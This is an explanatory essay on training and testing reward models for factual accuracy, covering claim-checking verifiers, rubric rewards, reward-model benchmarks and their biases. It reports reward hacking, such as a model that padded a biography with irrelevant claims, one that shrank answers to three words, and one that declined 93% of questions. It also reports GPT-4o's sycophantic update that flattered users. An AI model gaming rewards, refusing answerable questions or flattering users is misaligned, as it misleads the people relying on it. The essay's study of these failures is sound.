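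Long prose has no single correct answer to compare it with, so a claim-checking verifier splits it into claims, searches for evidence on each one, and uses a language model to judge whether the evidence supports it. VeriScore, one such verifier, checks each claim against ten web search results. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, biographies written by a model with 8 billion parameters contained 27.6 claims on average. At that length, one pass through about 3,700 training prompts, with four answers to each, would require roughly 400,000 claim checks.

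Claim-checking is also inexact. Two runs of VeriScore on the same answers produced identical lists of claims less than half the time. In one biography, it twice credited the claim that a woman was a community leader, because the second copy had a typo. If its search finds no support for a true claim, VeriScore gives that claim the same mark as a false one. Checking the biographies against Wikipedia instead of the web lowered the share of supported claims by about 20 points for models that wrote at length, and changed the ranking of the models. Good answers on a history forum often draw on monographs and archives, so the choice of sources could decide which answers count as accurate.

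A judge model with search can save some of this work by checking only the facts on which two answers differ. In *Agentic Reward Modeling* (Peng, Qi et al., 2025), a language model finds these differences, writes search queries about them, gathers evidence, and scores each answer 0 or 1. If two accounts of the council differ only in the closing date, the judge looks up only the date. This works for ranking two answers but not for enforcing a minimum standard, because the judge never checks a false claim that both answers make.

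Search doesn't always help such a judge. The system picked the right answer on 68.2% of the knowledge questions in JudgeBench, a test of judge models, when it relied on GPT-4o mini's own knowledge, but on only 60.7% when it used Google search. Peng and colleagues suspect that irrelevant search results caused the drop. But without search, the judge only compares an answer with another language model's knowledge, so the two may share mistakes.

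The fourth kind of verifier is a rubric that a model uses to grade answers, as in HealthBench. A rubric can cover anything its writers can put into words, and most of the effort goes into writing it. It fails when a criterion is too general, because a grading model without knowledge of pharmacology can't determine whether an answer about simvastatin "contains correct information".

### Rules for combining the scores

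Suppose a verifier scores accuracy and a preference model scores social qualities, both from 0 to 1. A wrong but charming answer gets 0.2 for accuracy and 0.9 for social qualities, and a correct but plain one gets 0.9 and 0.5.

| Rule | Wrong, charming | Right, plain | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 × accuracy + 0.7 × social | 0.69 | 0.62 | Wrong |
| 0.5 × accuracy + 0.5 × social | 0.55 | 0.70 | Right |
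| Accuracy × social | 0.18 | 0.45 | Right |
| Reject if accuracy is below 0.5, then use the first rule | Rejected | 0.62 | Right |

It may seem enough to raise the weight on accuracy a little. If a is the right answer's lead in accuracy and s is the wrong answer's lead in social qualities, a weighted sum ranks the right answer higher when the weight on accuracy exceeds

s / (a + s).

In this example, the weight on accuracy must exceed 0.4 / 1.1, or about 0.36. But if the accuracy score is the share of claims that are found to be correct, one dangerous error among ten claims lowers it by only 0.1. With the same 0.4 lead in charm, the weight on accuracy would then have to exceed 0.8.

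Under the threshold rule, charm can't make up for failing on accuracy, but it can still outweigh accuracy among the answers that pass. An answer with 0.5 for accuracy and 1.0 for social qualities passes and scores 0.85, well above the correct, plain answer. If the rule ranked passing answers by charm alone, the theorem about incomplete lists of attributes suggests that heavy training would push accuracy down to the threshold. Multiplying the scores has a similar weakness, since 0.5 × 1.0 is more than 0.9 × 0.5.

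Thresholds are easier to use for choosing among finished answers than for training. GRPO, one of the training methods that Wu surveys, samples several answers to a prompt and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. If every answer to a hard question falls below the threshold and gets zero, none is above the average, so the model learns nothing from that question. Designers can avoid this by giving each rejected answer a reward equal to its accuracy score minus 1. Every accepted answer still gets a higher reward than every rejected one, but more accurate rejected answers get higher rewards than less accurate ones.

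A threshold also needs a rule for refusals, because an answer that makes no claims makes no false ones. KnowRL, another of the methods that *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* examined, gives +2 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and +1 for declining to answer. If the model's chance of being right is p, an attempt earns on average

2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1,

which beats the +1 for declining only if p is above 2/3. In general, if a correct answer earns c, a wrong one costs w and a refusal earns r, attempting pays when p exceeds (r + w) / (c + w). Paying nothing for a refusal would lower KnowRL's break-even point to 1/3. An expert community can set this point deliberately. Physicians might want it well above 2/3 for questions about doses, while people trying to identify an old photograph may welcome a guess.

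### What a threshold costs when the verifier errs

Two researchers on the *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* team independently labelled 300 claims without seeing VeriScore's verdicts. Where they agreed, VeriScore was correct on 97% of the claims it had accepted but only 65% of those it had rejected.

Suppose VeriScore accepts half of the claims it sees, which falls between its rates on the untrained model's biographies and on that model's answers to more general questions. Out of 200 claims, it accepts 97 correctly and 3 wrongly, and rejects 65 correctly and 35 wrongly. It therefore rejects 35 of the 132 supported claims (27%) and accepts 3 of the 68 unsupported ones (4%). If its errors are independent, an answer with ten claims passes this often:

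| Threshold | All ten claims true | Nine true, one false |
|---|---|---|
| Every claim must check out | 5% | 0.3% |
| At least six of ten must check out | 90% | 81% |

The strict threshold rejects nearly every fully accurate answer. The lenient one keeps most of them but does little to stop a single false claim, which may be the one about the drug interaction. A short answer with two true claims would pass the strict threshold 54% of the time, so the strict threshold also favours short answers, whether or not they are more accurate.

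Some of these wrong rejections come from treating "no evidence found" as "false". If the verifier reports the two separately, the system can reject an answer when the evidence contradicts a claim and send it to an expert when the evidence doesn't settle an important one. Otherwise the threshold will wrongly reject more answers on obscure subjects, where true claims are hardest to confirm by search and where a community's specialists have the most to add.

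The 4% of false claims that the verifier accepts can matter more than it seems, because training reinforces whatever earns a reward. Suppose a model writes 16 answers to a question, each with a different false central claim. There is about a 51% chance that the verifier accepts at least one of those claims. If it does, that answer gets the highest reward, and the model learns to write more like it.

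### A preference score plus checks

Peng and colleagues built a system that adds a preference score to the results of several checks:

r(x, y) = λ × r_RM(x, y) + the sum of w_i × a_i(x, y).

Here r_RM is the score that an ordinary reward model gives answer y to prompt x, each a_i is the result of one check, and λ and the w_i are weights. A language model first reads the prompt and decides which checks to run. One check compares facts, as described above. Another finds requirements such as a word limit, writes a short Python program to test each one, and returns the share of requirements that the answer meets.

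The team set every weight to 1.0, but equal weights don't give the scores equal influence, because a score that varies more has more effect on the sum. If two answers' preference scores never differ by more than 1, an answer that gets 1 on a factual check always ranks above one that gets 0, at least when no other check applies, so the sum behaves much like a threshold.

The preference score came from ArmoRM, the model with 19 rated attributes. The table gives the percentage of pairs each version predicted correctly, with GPT-4o mini running the checks from memory. In RM-Bench's hard pairs, the wrong answer is written in the more elaborate style.

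| Test | ArmoRM alone | With checks |
|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench chat questions, normal pairs | 76.7 | 86.0 |
| RM-Bench chat questions, hard pairs | 34.6 | 60.2 |
| JudgeBench, knowledge questions | 51.9 | 68.2 |
| IFBench, one requirement broken | 59.5 | 78.0 |

On the hard pairs, ArmoRM alone chose the wrong answer about two-thirds of the time. The gain depends on the step-by-step factual check, not just on adding a second model. Replacing that check with a single overall score from GPT-4o mini lowered the result on RM-Bench from 73.1% to 54.0%. The checking model also needs enough factual knowledge. With Llama 3 8B as the checker, the system got 52.9% on JudgeBench, barely better than guessing.

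The system also makes errors by choosing the wrong check. When the researchers chose the check for it, its scores rose by about 2 to 4 points on all three tests.

They also trained a language model with 7 billion parameters on the choices of the system version that ran on small open models. The model wrote eight answers to each of 20,000 prompts, and the highest- and lowest-scoring answers to each prompt became a training pair. On TriviaQA, a test of factual questions, the model scored 54.8% before this training, 51.6% after training on ArmoRM's choices, and 55.3% after training on the combined system's choices. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, the score rose from 39.5% to 44.4% with ArmoRM and to 48.5% with the combined system. The checks mainly prevented a loss on TriviaQA, which is still useful to a designer who wants better style without losing accuracy.

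### Training on rubric scores

Many expert questions can't be scored by running a test or matching a single answer. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* cites work that used verifiable rewards for problems with fixed answers and rubric rewards for open-ended questions, and found that the mixture worked better than either one alone.

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, trained models with 7 billion parameters on rubric scores for about 20,000 medical and 20,000 scientific prompts. A language model used a reference answer to write a rubric of 7 to 20 criteria for each prompt, and labelled each criterion essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. During training, GPT-4o mini graded the trained models' answers. In one version, the reward was the weighted share of criteria met, much like HealthBench's score.

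Essential criteria had a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3 and pitfalls 0.9, with points given for avoiding them. In another version, which did best overall, the judge used the whole rubric to give each answer a single score from 1 to 10. Compared with a judge that scored without a rubric, this version brought relative gains of up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. GPT-4o mini scored the answers both in training and on HealthBench, so some of the HealthBench gain may reflect that model's biases. This is a less likely explanation for the GPQA-Diamond gain because those questions have known answers.

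A further experiment on HealthBench shows where the improvement came from.

| Training reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Judge's mark, no rubric or reference answer | 23.9% |
| Judge's mark, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric that people wrote | 34.8% |
| Rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

The reference answer adds about 4 points even with a rubric, probably because it supplies facts that the model writing the rubric may lack. In the main experiments, a fixed rubric with general criteria, such as conciseness and correct information, did worse than rubrics written for each prompt. This is another reason to be wary of fixed lists, even ones that include correctness.

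As with the rubric on grapefruit juice, a dangerous answer can still score higher than a safe one. One of the published medical examples is a question about how much sodium bicarbonate to give a man with severe acidosis in the first four hours. The standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but the reference answer recommends only about 150 at first, because correcting the acidosis too quickly is risky. The rubric has seven criteria, whose training weights total 5.3.

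Suppose one answer explains the formula and the patient's results in detail, then recommends the full 780. A lenient judge could credit it for the formula (1.0), the worked calculation (0.7), the patient's data (0.7) and the interpretation (0.3), for a score of 2.7 / 5.3 = 51%. A second answer recommends 150 and explains the danger of correcting too fast, but omits the calculation. It gets credit for the dose (1.0), the reason for a partial correction (0.7) and the avoided pitfall (0.9), for a score of 2.6 / 5.3 = 49%. A strict judge would deny the first answer credit for the calculation, because that criterion also asks for the safer dose, and its score would fall to 38%. The ranking therefore depends on how strictly the judge reads one criterion, and making the safe dose compulsory would remove that dependence.

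Gunjal and colleagues found that dropping the importance labels didn't lower the HealthBench score, which was 38.8% without them and 37.2% with them. Weighting criteria by importance may still matter for accuracy, because HealthBench's scoring can reward wide coverage over meeting one essential criterion. The team also didn't test whether longer training would teach a model to exploit its rubrics.

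### Telling the judge what comes first

Writing a rubric for every prompt takes time, and a poor rubric can make a judge worse. In *Beyond Rubrics*, Yue, Wu and colleagues (2026) instead gave judges a reusable set of instructions, called a skill, for each kind of question. A skill has a workflow, which sets the order in which the judge compares answers, and principles for particular situations. It can specify, for example, when factual accuracy takes priority over following the user's instructions.

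To create a skill, a language model studies a judge's attempts at 100 cases with known winners and drafts several workflows. The procedure keeps the workflows that score best on those cases, adds principles to them, and selects the best version. This procedure raised the score of a small judge, Qwen3-8B, from 52.2% to 64.3% on the factual questions in RewardBench 2, where the judge picks one of four answers. It raised the score of the stronger DeepSeek-V4-Flash from 69.1% to 84.4% on the same questions. When Qwen3-8B wrote its own rubric for each question, its score fell to 45.3%.

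Yue and colleagues attribute many of the rubric failures to the model writing the rubric before it sees the answers. For a question about the Council of Constance, the model might write a rubric that requires clear dates and historical context, without noting that the answers disagree on whether the year is 1417 or 1418.

Priorities that suit one kind of question can do harm on another. A skill developed for judging whether answers stay on topic cut the score on factual questions by about 21% compared with using no skill. Instructions also don't supply knowledge a judge lacks. On pairs of medical answers adapted from HealthBench, skills significantly helped only one judge, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and the team attributes the lack of improvement in the others partly to the knowledge those questions require. Of the four conditions for representing a quality, a skill can help with weight, by making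 accuracy count for more, but it does little to help a judge detect accuracy. The team hasn't yet tested these skills as rewards in reinforcement learning.

### What factuality rewards pay for

A verifier is open to the same objection as a short list of social traits, because it measures only part of what makes an answer accurate and useful. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (October 2026) shows this for rewards designed specifically to improve factuality. The study rebuilt five training methods, first in their original set-ups and then with a single model and a shared set of tests. None fully reproduced its published results. On the shared tests, only two methods improved significantly on the untrained model. FactGRPO made a small gain on biographies once irrelevant claims were excluded, and FAITH's gain came from extremely short answers.

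FactGRPO's reward, apart from a small bonus for relevance, is

S / (1 + T),

where T is the number of claims in an answer and S is the number that the evidence supports. Asked for a biography of a garden designer named Diego Suarez, a model trained on this reward said that it had no information about him. It then described what garden designers do and named some famous ones. The answer earned 0.93, which is about what 13 supported claims out of 13 would give. The untrained model's biographies averaged 12.0 supported claims out of 27.6, which would earn about 0.42. A bare admission of ignorance, with no claims at all, earns zero.

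That example comes from a run without the relevance bonus, but the bonus is at most 0.1, and a second run that included it gave similar results. The results don't establish that training increased the filler, because irrelevant true claims appeared in 36% of FactGRPO's biographies and in up to 46% of those from other models that wrote at length. The team trained FactGRPO for only about a tenth of the published number of steps, so the model might have exploited the reward more with longer training.

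FAITH shows the opposite problem. Its training data consisted of short answers, and the average biography shrank from 274 words to 3. These biographies had the highest share of supported claims of any method (37.4%, compared with 35.1% for the untrained model), but averaged only 0.4 supported claims each.

KnowRL's published model looks better by its own measure for a similar reason. On 500 short factual questions, the share of its attempted answers that were correct rose from 2.0% to 5.7%, close to the published gain. But it declined 93.0% of the questions, compared with 10.2% before training, and its number of correct answers fell from nine to two. The reward doesn't always have this effect. A model the team trained with the paper's settings and its preliminary training stage declined only about 0.2% of the time.

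If these rewards all measured factuality well, they should rank answers similarly. The team scored each method's answers with every method's reward, leaving out FAITH's answers because they were too short to compare. The reward from one method, FLAME, scored the untrained model's answers higher than the FLAME-trained model's. The KnowRL and FAITH rewards both scored FLAME's answers higher than the untrained model's, although none of the benchmarks did. FactGRPO's reward scored its own model's answers highest, but only because every other model's answers failed its format check.

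These results come from one small model and one training run per method, so larger models or longer training could change them. The shared tests also depend on verifiers that make errors, so the tests could have missed a real improvement in accuracy.

Adding a relevance check could help, but the check also makes mistakes. In the researchers' audit, the language model that judged relevance was right about 99% of the claims it kept but only 55% of those it removed, so using it as a reward would often penalise claims that belonged in the answer.

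The team recommends reporting the number of claims and the refusal rate alongside any factuality score, which would have exposed the three-word biographies and the refusals. Designers should also regularly read the answers that earn the highest rewards. A reader would have seen immediately that the answer to a question about Diego Suarez was about gardening.

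## Testing whether a reward model tracks accuracy

Before designers train a language model with a reward model, they need to know whether the reward model ranks correct answers above incorrect ones. The usual test counts how often it gives the correct answer in a pair the higher score. A high count proves little if the correct answers are also better written. If the correct answer is better written in 85% of pairs, a reward model that scores only style will get 85% on the test.

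Suppose a test has 200 pairs of answers, and the right answer is better written in half of them and worse written in the other half. A reward model picks the right answer in 95% of the first half but only 45% of the second. Its overall score is 70%, with a margin of error of about 6 points at 95% confidence, so it looks clearly better than guessing. But it may be no better than guessing when the wrong answer is better written, and well-written wrong answers are what a language model learns to produce when it trains against a reward that favours style. The 45% comes from only 100 pairs, so its margin is about 10 points. Narrowing that to 5 points would take about 380 pairs in which the wrong answer is better written.

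### Every style against every other

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) reports these cases separately. Each question has a right answer and a wrong one, each written in three styles: short, detailed in plain text, and detailed with formatting such as headings and lists. Comparing every right version with every wrong version gives nine pairs per question.

| | Wrong, short | Wrong, detailed | Wrong, formatted |
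|---|---|---|---|
| Right, short | Same style | Hard | Hard |
| Right, detailed | Easy | Same style | Hard |
| Right, formatted | Easy | Easy | Same style |

GPT-4o wrote both the right and the wrong answers in about four-fifths of the test, so a reward model can't succeed there just by recognising the work of a stronger language model. For general questions, GPT-4o inserted factual errors into its own right answers, and people checked that the originals were correct and that the errors were really there. For maths and code, GPT-4o wrote several answers to each problem, and the test uses one that passed an automatic check and one that failed. The fourth part covers safety and tests whether a reward model can tell proper refusals from improper ones. For the harmful requests in this part, an uncensored version of Llama wrote the wrong answers.

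Liu and colleagues tested nearly 40 reward models in 2024. Three of them show why the average isn't enough.

| Reward model | Easy | Same style | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 | 70.1 |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0 | 71.4 | 56.1 | 69.5 |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5 | 67.6 | 69.4 | 64.8 |

The Skywork model had the highest average, but it did worse than guessing on the hard pairs. It picked the right answer on only 28.4% of the hard maths pairs. Its safety score of 95.7% also raised its average considerably, as it averaged 61.5% over the other three parts.

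The earlier calculation that separated accuracy from length in the history forum's labels also works here. If c is the advantage of being right and s is the advantage of the richer style, the easy pairs give c + s and the hard pairs give c − s. For the Skywork model, c is 0.98 and s is 1.11, so style counted for slightly more than being right. For Nemotron, c is 0.85 and s is 0.60. These figures are rough because they average over different subjects and styles, but they fit the remaining column fairly well. A c of 0.98 predicts 73% on same-style pairs, and the Skywork model scored 74.7%.

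SOLAR has the best hard score in the table, but its s is −0.26. It scores plainer answers higher, which happens to help on the hard pairs. Choosing a reward model by its hard score alone could select one that penalizes thorough answers. The same-style score better indicates whether a model detects errors, and the gap between easy and hard scores shows how much style affects its scores, in either direction.

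The team's opening example shows how little an error can affect the score. An 8-billion-parameter reward model gave 4.48 to an answer that said Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition, which the team considers correct. Changing "superposition" to "entanglement" lowered the score to 4.47. Adding a closing clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the wrong version raised it to 4.66. The example also shows why specialists should check a test's labels, since a physicist might object that the cat's state is entangled with the atom's.

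RM-Bench has other weaknesses as a test of accuracy. Its section on general facts has only 129 or 183 questions (the paper gives both counts). Detailed wrong answers there average 406 tokens and detailed right ones 351, so pairs matched for style aren't fully matched for length. The short versions are GPT-4o summaries averaging about 40 tokens. A summary that short could omit a wrong answer's false claim, and Liu and colleagues don't describe checking for this. Such omissions would affect the easy pairs and some of the same-style pairs, but not the hard pairs, where the wrong answer is always one of the longer versions.

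The same test was also applied to a separate correctness score from Nemotron-340B-Reward, a model from NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 project that rates each answer on correctness, verbosity and other attributes. The correctness scores clearly separated right answers from wrong ones only in the safety part. In maths and code, where correctness is easiest to define, the scores for right and wrong answers overlapped heavily, so they largely failed to measure correctness.

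### Natural errors and planted ones

A test also depends on where its errors come from. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) compared two sources by having nine language models answer real users' questions, sometimes normally and sometimes with instructions to include subtle factual errors. In one published example, an answer about the difference between Test and one-day cricket invents a "bat-smacking bonus".

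GPT-4o then labelled each answer accurate or inaccurate. The team assembled sets of four answers, each with one accurate answer, and asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which of the four was the most accurate. They dropped the sets where the two models disagreed, which were about 30% of the total. The final factuality test has 475 questions, and random guessing scores 25%.

Reward models were least accurate on sets where all the wrong answers contained natural errors. One likely reason is that a language model told to make a mistake produces something odd, like the cricket bonus, while a natural error is plausible to the language model that made it. It may also be plausible to a reward model built on a similar language model.

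Labelling mistakes may also explain part of the difference. A planted error is probably present, since someone asked for it, but a natural error is present only if the two judges are right. Mislabelled examples make a test look harder than it is. Designers can check for them by having specialists review a sample of the natural errors that reward models miss.

Malik and colleagues mixed the two kinds of error because using only natural errors would have left fewer questions. A little under half of the questions have natural errors, so a reward model will probably do worse than its published score suggests if the language model it is used with makes only natural errors.

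The best factuality score in their main results was 87.2%, from LMUnit, a language-model judge with 72 billion parameters. The best direct reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, scored 84.6%. Choosing the best of four is harder than choosing the better of two. If the three wrong answers are equally tempting, the Bradley-Terry formula extended to four answers gives

share correct = 1 / (1 + 3e^(−g)),

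where g is the right answer's lead in score. A share of 84.6% means that g is about 2.8, which corresponds to 94% on ordinary pairs.

That is a good result, but the test measures agreement with two language models on questions where those two agreed. If both gave 1417 as the year the Council of Constance ended, the test would label the correct answer, 1418, inaccurate and penalise a reward model for getting the date right. This probably matters little for questions about cricket, but it could matter a great deal for an expert community, because specialists are most useful on the questions that general models get wrong.

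### Choosing among many answers

A reward model can score well on pairs of answers and still have a rare but serious flaw. Suppose it ranks right answers above wrong ones except when the wrong answer contains a feature it greatly overrates, which happens in one wrong answer in 20. It then scores 95% on pairs of one right and one wrong answer. But if it picks the best of 32 answers, 16 of which are wrong, the chance that at least one of the 16 has the overrated feature is 1 − 0.95^16, or 56%, so it picks a wrong answer more than half the time.

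Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, tested whether reward models track accuracy with a benchmark called Preference Proxy Evaluations. One part has 2,555 prompts, each with 32 answers written by the same language model. The prompts come from five existing tests of general knowledge, mathematics, graduate-level science, programming and following instructions, and automatic checks determine which answers are correct. The team removed most prompts where fewer than 10% or more than 90% of the answers were correct. They plotted how often the answer a reward model scored highest was correct as the number of answers rose from 1 to 32. On the programming problems, many reward models' top-scored answers were correct less often as the number of answers grew.

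The team also drew pairs from the same answers, each with one right answer and one wrong one. The best reward model, Athene-RM-70B, picked the right answer 69% of the time on average, while ArmoRM, with its 19 rated attributes, did so 61% of the time. On the science questions, even Athene was right only 59% of the time.

Frick and colleagues included a baseline that always favours the longer answer. It scored 46% overall but only 31% on programming, so always choosing the shorter program would have been right about 69% of the time. Only one of the 15 reward models and judges listed did better than that. A reward model with a slight bias towards shorter answers could therefore score well on this part of the test without detecting any errors. Designers should run the same baseline, in both directions, on any test they build.

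The other part of the benchmark contains 16,038 pairs from Chatbot Arena, as LMArena was then called, with votes from 6,120 people. It measures users' preferences, so it can't replace a test of accuracy. Keeping the two parts separate lets a designer see when a reward model improves on one but not the other.

JudgeBench, which Peng and colleagues used to test their fact-checking system, also pairs two answers from the same language model. Each pair has one objectively correct answer and one incorrect answer to a difficult question on knowledge, reasoning, maths or code.

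These are high published scores on the four tests. They come from different years and kinds of model, so they don't form a ranking, and newer models may have scored higher.

| Test | Guessing | High score | Achieved by |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench, all parts | 50% | 87.1% | A judge trained partly on human reasons, 2026 |
| JudgeBench | 50% | 82.0% | A judge trained partly on human reasons, 2026 |
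| RewardBench 2, factuality | 25% | 87.2% | LMUnit, 2025 |
| Preference Proxy Evaluations, correctness pairs | 50% | 69% | Athene-RM-70B, 2024 |

### What reward models detect, and what overrides it

Reward models detect many errors. On same-style pairs in RM-Bench, where style gives little help, good models scored at least 20 points above chance even in 2024. A model that scored responses only on tone could not reach the factuality results seen on RewardBench 2, unless the errors came with a recognizable style.

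A retraining experiment suggests that reward models may detect more than their scores on the hard part of RM-Bench imply. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter reward model on a public set of preference pairs. They estimated how each pair affected the model's errors on the easy, same-style and hard parts of RM-Bench, then reweighted the pairs and trained again without adding pairs or changing labels.

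| RM-Bench pairs | Original weights | New weights |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 87.6 | 73.6 |
| Same style | 70.6 | 69.1 |
| Hard | 42.4 | 56.6 |

The hard score rose by 14.2 points and the easy score fell by 14.0, while the same-style score barely changed. Retraining therefore reduced the influence of style on the model's judgments without making it better at detecting errors. Of the four conditions for representing a quality, weight was the problem on many hard pairs, and detection still limits the model to about 70% when style is equal. The team chose the weights using RM-Bench, so the gain on RM-Bench isn't independent evidence of improvement. On RewardBench 2, the average fell slightly, from 77.4% to 76.0%.

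Newer reward models have a different mix of biases. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five of them, including the Skywork model that led RewardBench 2. To test for length bias, it used school maths problems and compared a wrong answer of about 184 words with a right answer of about 171 words, then with a wordier version of the same right answer, at about 477 words. An old reward model picked the right answer more often when it was wordy, while several of the newer ones picked it less often. Their developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for length, and the models had learned to penalise length instead. That could hurt a community of historians, whose good answers are often long.

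Expressing uncertainty had a larger effect. When the team put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of a right answer and compared it with a wrong answer stated directly, the reward models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. When both versions of an answer were wrong, all five models scored the confident one higher.

Reward models also tend to favour answers that agree with the user. Fein and colleagues selected questions that each reward model could answer correctly, then added a wrong suggestion to the user's message. The models then favoured the suggested wrong answer between 24% and 63% of the time. For example, if a user writes "I think the Council of Constance ended in 1417", a reward model that would have ranked 1418 first may rank 1417 first instead. Here too, the model gives accuracy too little weight, since it could pick the right answer without the suggestion.

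The team could partly repair the bias against uncertainty without retraining. They averaged the model's internal encodings of hedged answers, subtracted the average for the same answers without the hedge, and scaled the result to length 1. This gives a direction p that stands for hedging. They then removed it from the encoding h of every answer before computing the score:

h′ = h − (p · h) p.

After this change, the models penalised hedging less. Where a model had ranked the plain answers correctly, it still scored the direct version of an answer higher than the hedged one, but where it had ranked them wrongly, it scored the hedged version higher. So the reward models had some information about which answers deserved confidence, but their general penalty on hedging had hidden it. The average RewardBench 2 score stayed at 70.1%.

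The same method failed for agreement with the user. Removing that direction made the models less likely to favour a user's wrong suggestion, but it also made them less likely to favour a right one or had other drawbacks. Fein and colleagues conclude that agreement is mixed up with useful signals inside the model. They also found that rewards correlate weakly with how typical an answer is of particular language models' writing. The correlation averages about 0.1 but reaches 0.2 to 0.4 for some language models. Malik and colleagues found that reward models rank answers from the language model they were built on slightly higher than other reward models do. A test whose answers all come from one language model can therefore raise some reward models' scores and lower others'.

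### Checking reasons as well as verdicts

The written reasons in HelpSteer3 have already exposed judges that picked the preferred answer for a flawed reason, which may not hold for the next pair. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, used the same reasons to score judges. They had GPT-5 split each human explanation into separate points and kept the cases with three to seven points. A judge then lists its own five main reasons before giving a verdict, and another language model matches the two lists, using each of the judge's reasons at most once. The result, which they call rationale consistency, is

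matched human reasons / all human reasons,

averaged over the cases.

In one example, a user asks for advertisements for a game called Tips, with a limit of 100. The human expert read this as 100 characters and preferred the second of two answers, noting that the first left out the game's name, used hashtags and broke the limit, and that the second failed to mention playing in advance. Two OpenAI models, o3 and the smaller o3-mini, also chose the second answer. The larger model checked the length, identified the missing name, and matched three of the expert's four points. The response from o3-mini matched none of them. It listed the second answer's emoji as a strength and credited a heading that claimed the ads were under 100 characters, without checking whether they were.

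Among 19 language models, those that reached correct verdicts at similar rates often gave very different reasons. The rationale consistency of o3-mini was almost 50% lower than that of o3, though their verdicts were about equally accurate. Even the best models matched only about 40% of the points humans made.

That figure overstates the judge's failure. A judge that lists five reasons can't match more than five of seven points, and two careful people wouldn't produce the same list either. The measure also gives no credit for a valid reason that the human rater missed. For an expert community, the most useful version of the measure would count only the points that name a false claim. If a historian rejected an answer because it wrongly dates the end of the council to 1417, a judge that rejects the same answer for "lack of context" agrees with the historian's verdict but has not detected the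 error.

Wang and colleagues also used human reasons in training. They multiplied the reward for a correct verdict by a score for matching the human reasons, so a judge received no reward for a correct verdict with no matching reason. The resulting judge scored 3 points higher on RM-Bench and 7 points higher on JudgeBench than judges trained on verdicts alone (its scores are in the table above). Its rationale consistency was 37%, compared with 25% for verdict-only training.

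A direct reward model outputs a score without an explanation, but designers can test what the score depends on by making small edits. They take an answer the model scores highly and change one fact, leaving the rest alone. If the score barely changes, as in the Schrödinger's cat example, the high score came from something other than that fact.

### From the reward to the trained model

Training with a good reward model can still produce a bad language model. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and began withdrawing it within days because it flattered users and endorsed their mistaken or harmful ideas. In a post that May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, OpenAI explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This reward may have weakened the main one, which had been limiting flattery.

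Before the release, OpenAI's standard evaluations were positive, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery among its release checks and went ahead because the other results were good. It later called this the wrong decision. The ratings and the trial both measured whether users were pleased, so agreement between them was weak evidence about anything else. A company can't hold back every release over doubts as vague as the testers' were, but a test of how often the model endorsed users' false claims would have quantified their concern.

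A reward model's benchmark score doesn't fully predict the results of training with it either. Malik and colleagues trained the same language model with 17 different reward models. Before this training, the language model averaged 54.1 on nine tests of skills such as maths and knowledge. One reward model scored 72.9% on RewardBench 2, but training with it raised the average only to 54.5. Another scored just 55.6% on the benchmark, and training with it raised the average to 60.7. Only the second had been built on the same language model that it was used to train. Malik and colleagues recommend applying a good reward model's recipe to one's own language model instead of downloading the top-ranked reward model.

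RewardBench 2 was much better at predicting how well reward models choose among finished answers. When 113 reward models each picked the best of 16 answers, their benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the answers they picked, and the factuality section was the best predictor.

Frick and colleagues found a similar gap between reward models' test scores and the results of training with them. They trained nine copies of a language model, each with a different reward model, and put them on Chatbot Arena, where users cast 12,190 votes. Four of the copies rated no higher than the original model, including one trained with the Skywork model that led RM-Bench in 2024. Users' votes don't measure accuracy, so these four may have become more accurate without becoming more popular, but the team didn't test that. A reward model's score in its weakest category tended to predict its copy's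 rating better than its average score did. The team suggests that a language model in training can exploit a reward model's weakness in any one area.

### A test for an expert community

Suppose the history forum has trained its reward model and now wants to test it. It held back 400 factual pairs, and the test relies mainly on the about 200 in which exactly one answer has a serious error.

1. Keep the pairs out of training, and keep other pairs about the same questions out too. If anyone uses the results to adjust weights or training data, the forum needs new pairs for the final test.
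2. Use natural errors wherever possible, including some from the language model that the forum plans to train, and report planted errors separately. Take answers from several language models.
3. Write each answer in a plain style and a polished one, and have a historian confirm that the rewriting didn't add, remove or correct any errors.
4. Report three scores: style favours the right answer, style is equal, and style favours the wrong answer. Report how well a length-only baseline does on the same pairs.
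5. Repeat the same-style pairs with small changes, such as a hedge in front of the right answer or a user who suggests the wrong one.
6. Break the results down by subfield, with the number of pairs in each.
7. Check the language model that results from training on the reward.

Rewriting the answers gets more information from scarce expert labels. If the forum sorted its 200 pairs by their existing style, the style would favour the wrong answer in perhaps 100 of them, and a score of 45% on those would have a margin of error of about 10 points. With two versions of every answer, all 200 questions appear in each of the three conditions, and the margin falls to about 7 points. The four combinations of plain and polished give 800 comparisons, but the forum shouldn't treat these as independent when calculating margins, because they come from only 200 questions.

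The results might look like this for two candidate reward models. The figures are invented.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Style favours the right answer | 96% | 84% |
| Same style | 78% | 77% |
| Style favours the wrong answer | 42% | 67% |
| Same style, right answer hedged | 51% | 70% |

Both models detect about the same number of errors when style is equal. Model B is the better reward for training because it misses fewer of those errors when the wrong answer is polished or sounds confident. A test in which the right answer was usually also the polished one would have favoured Model A.

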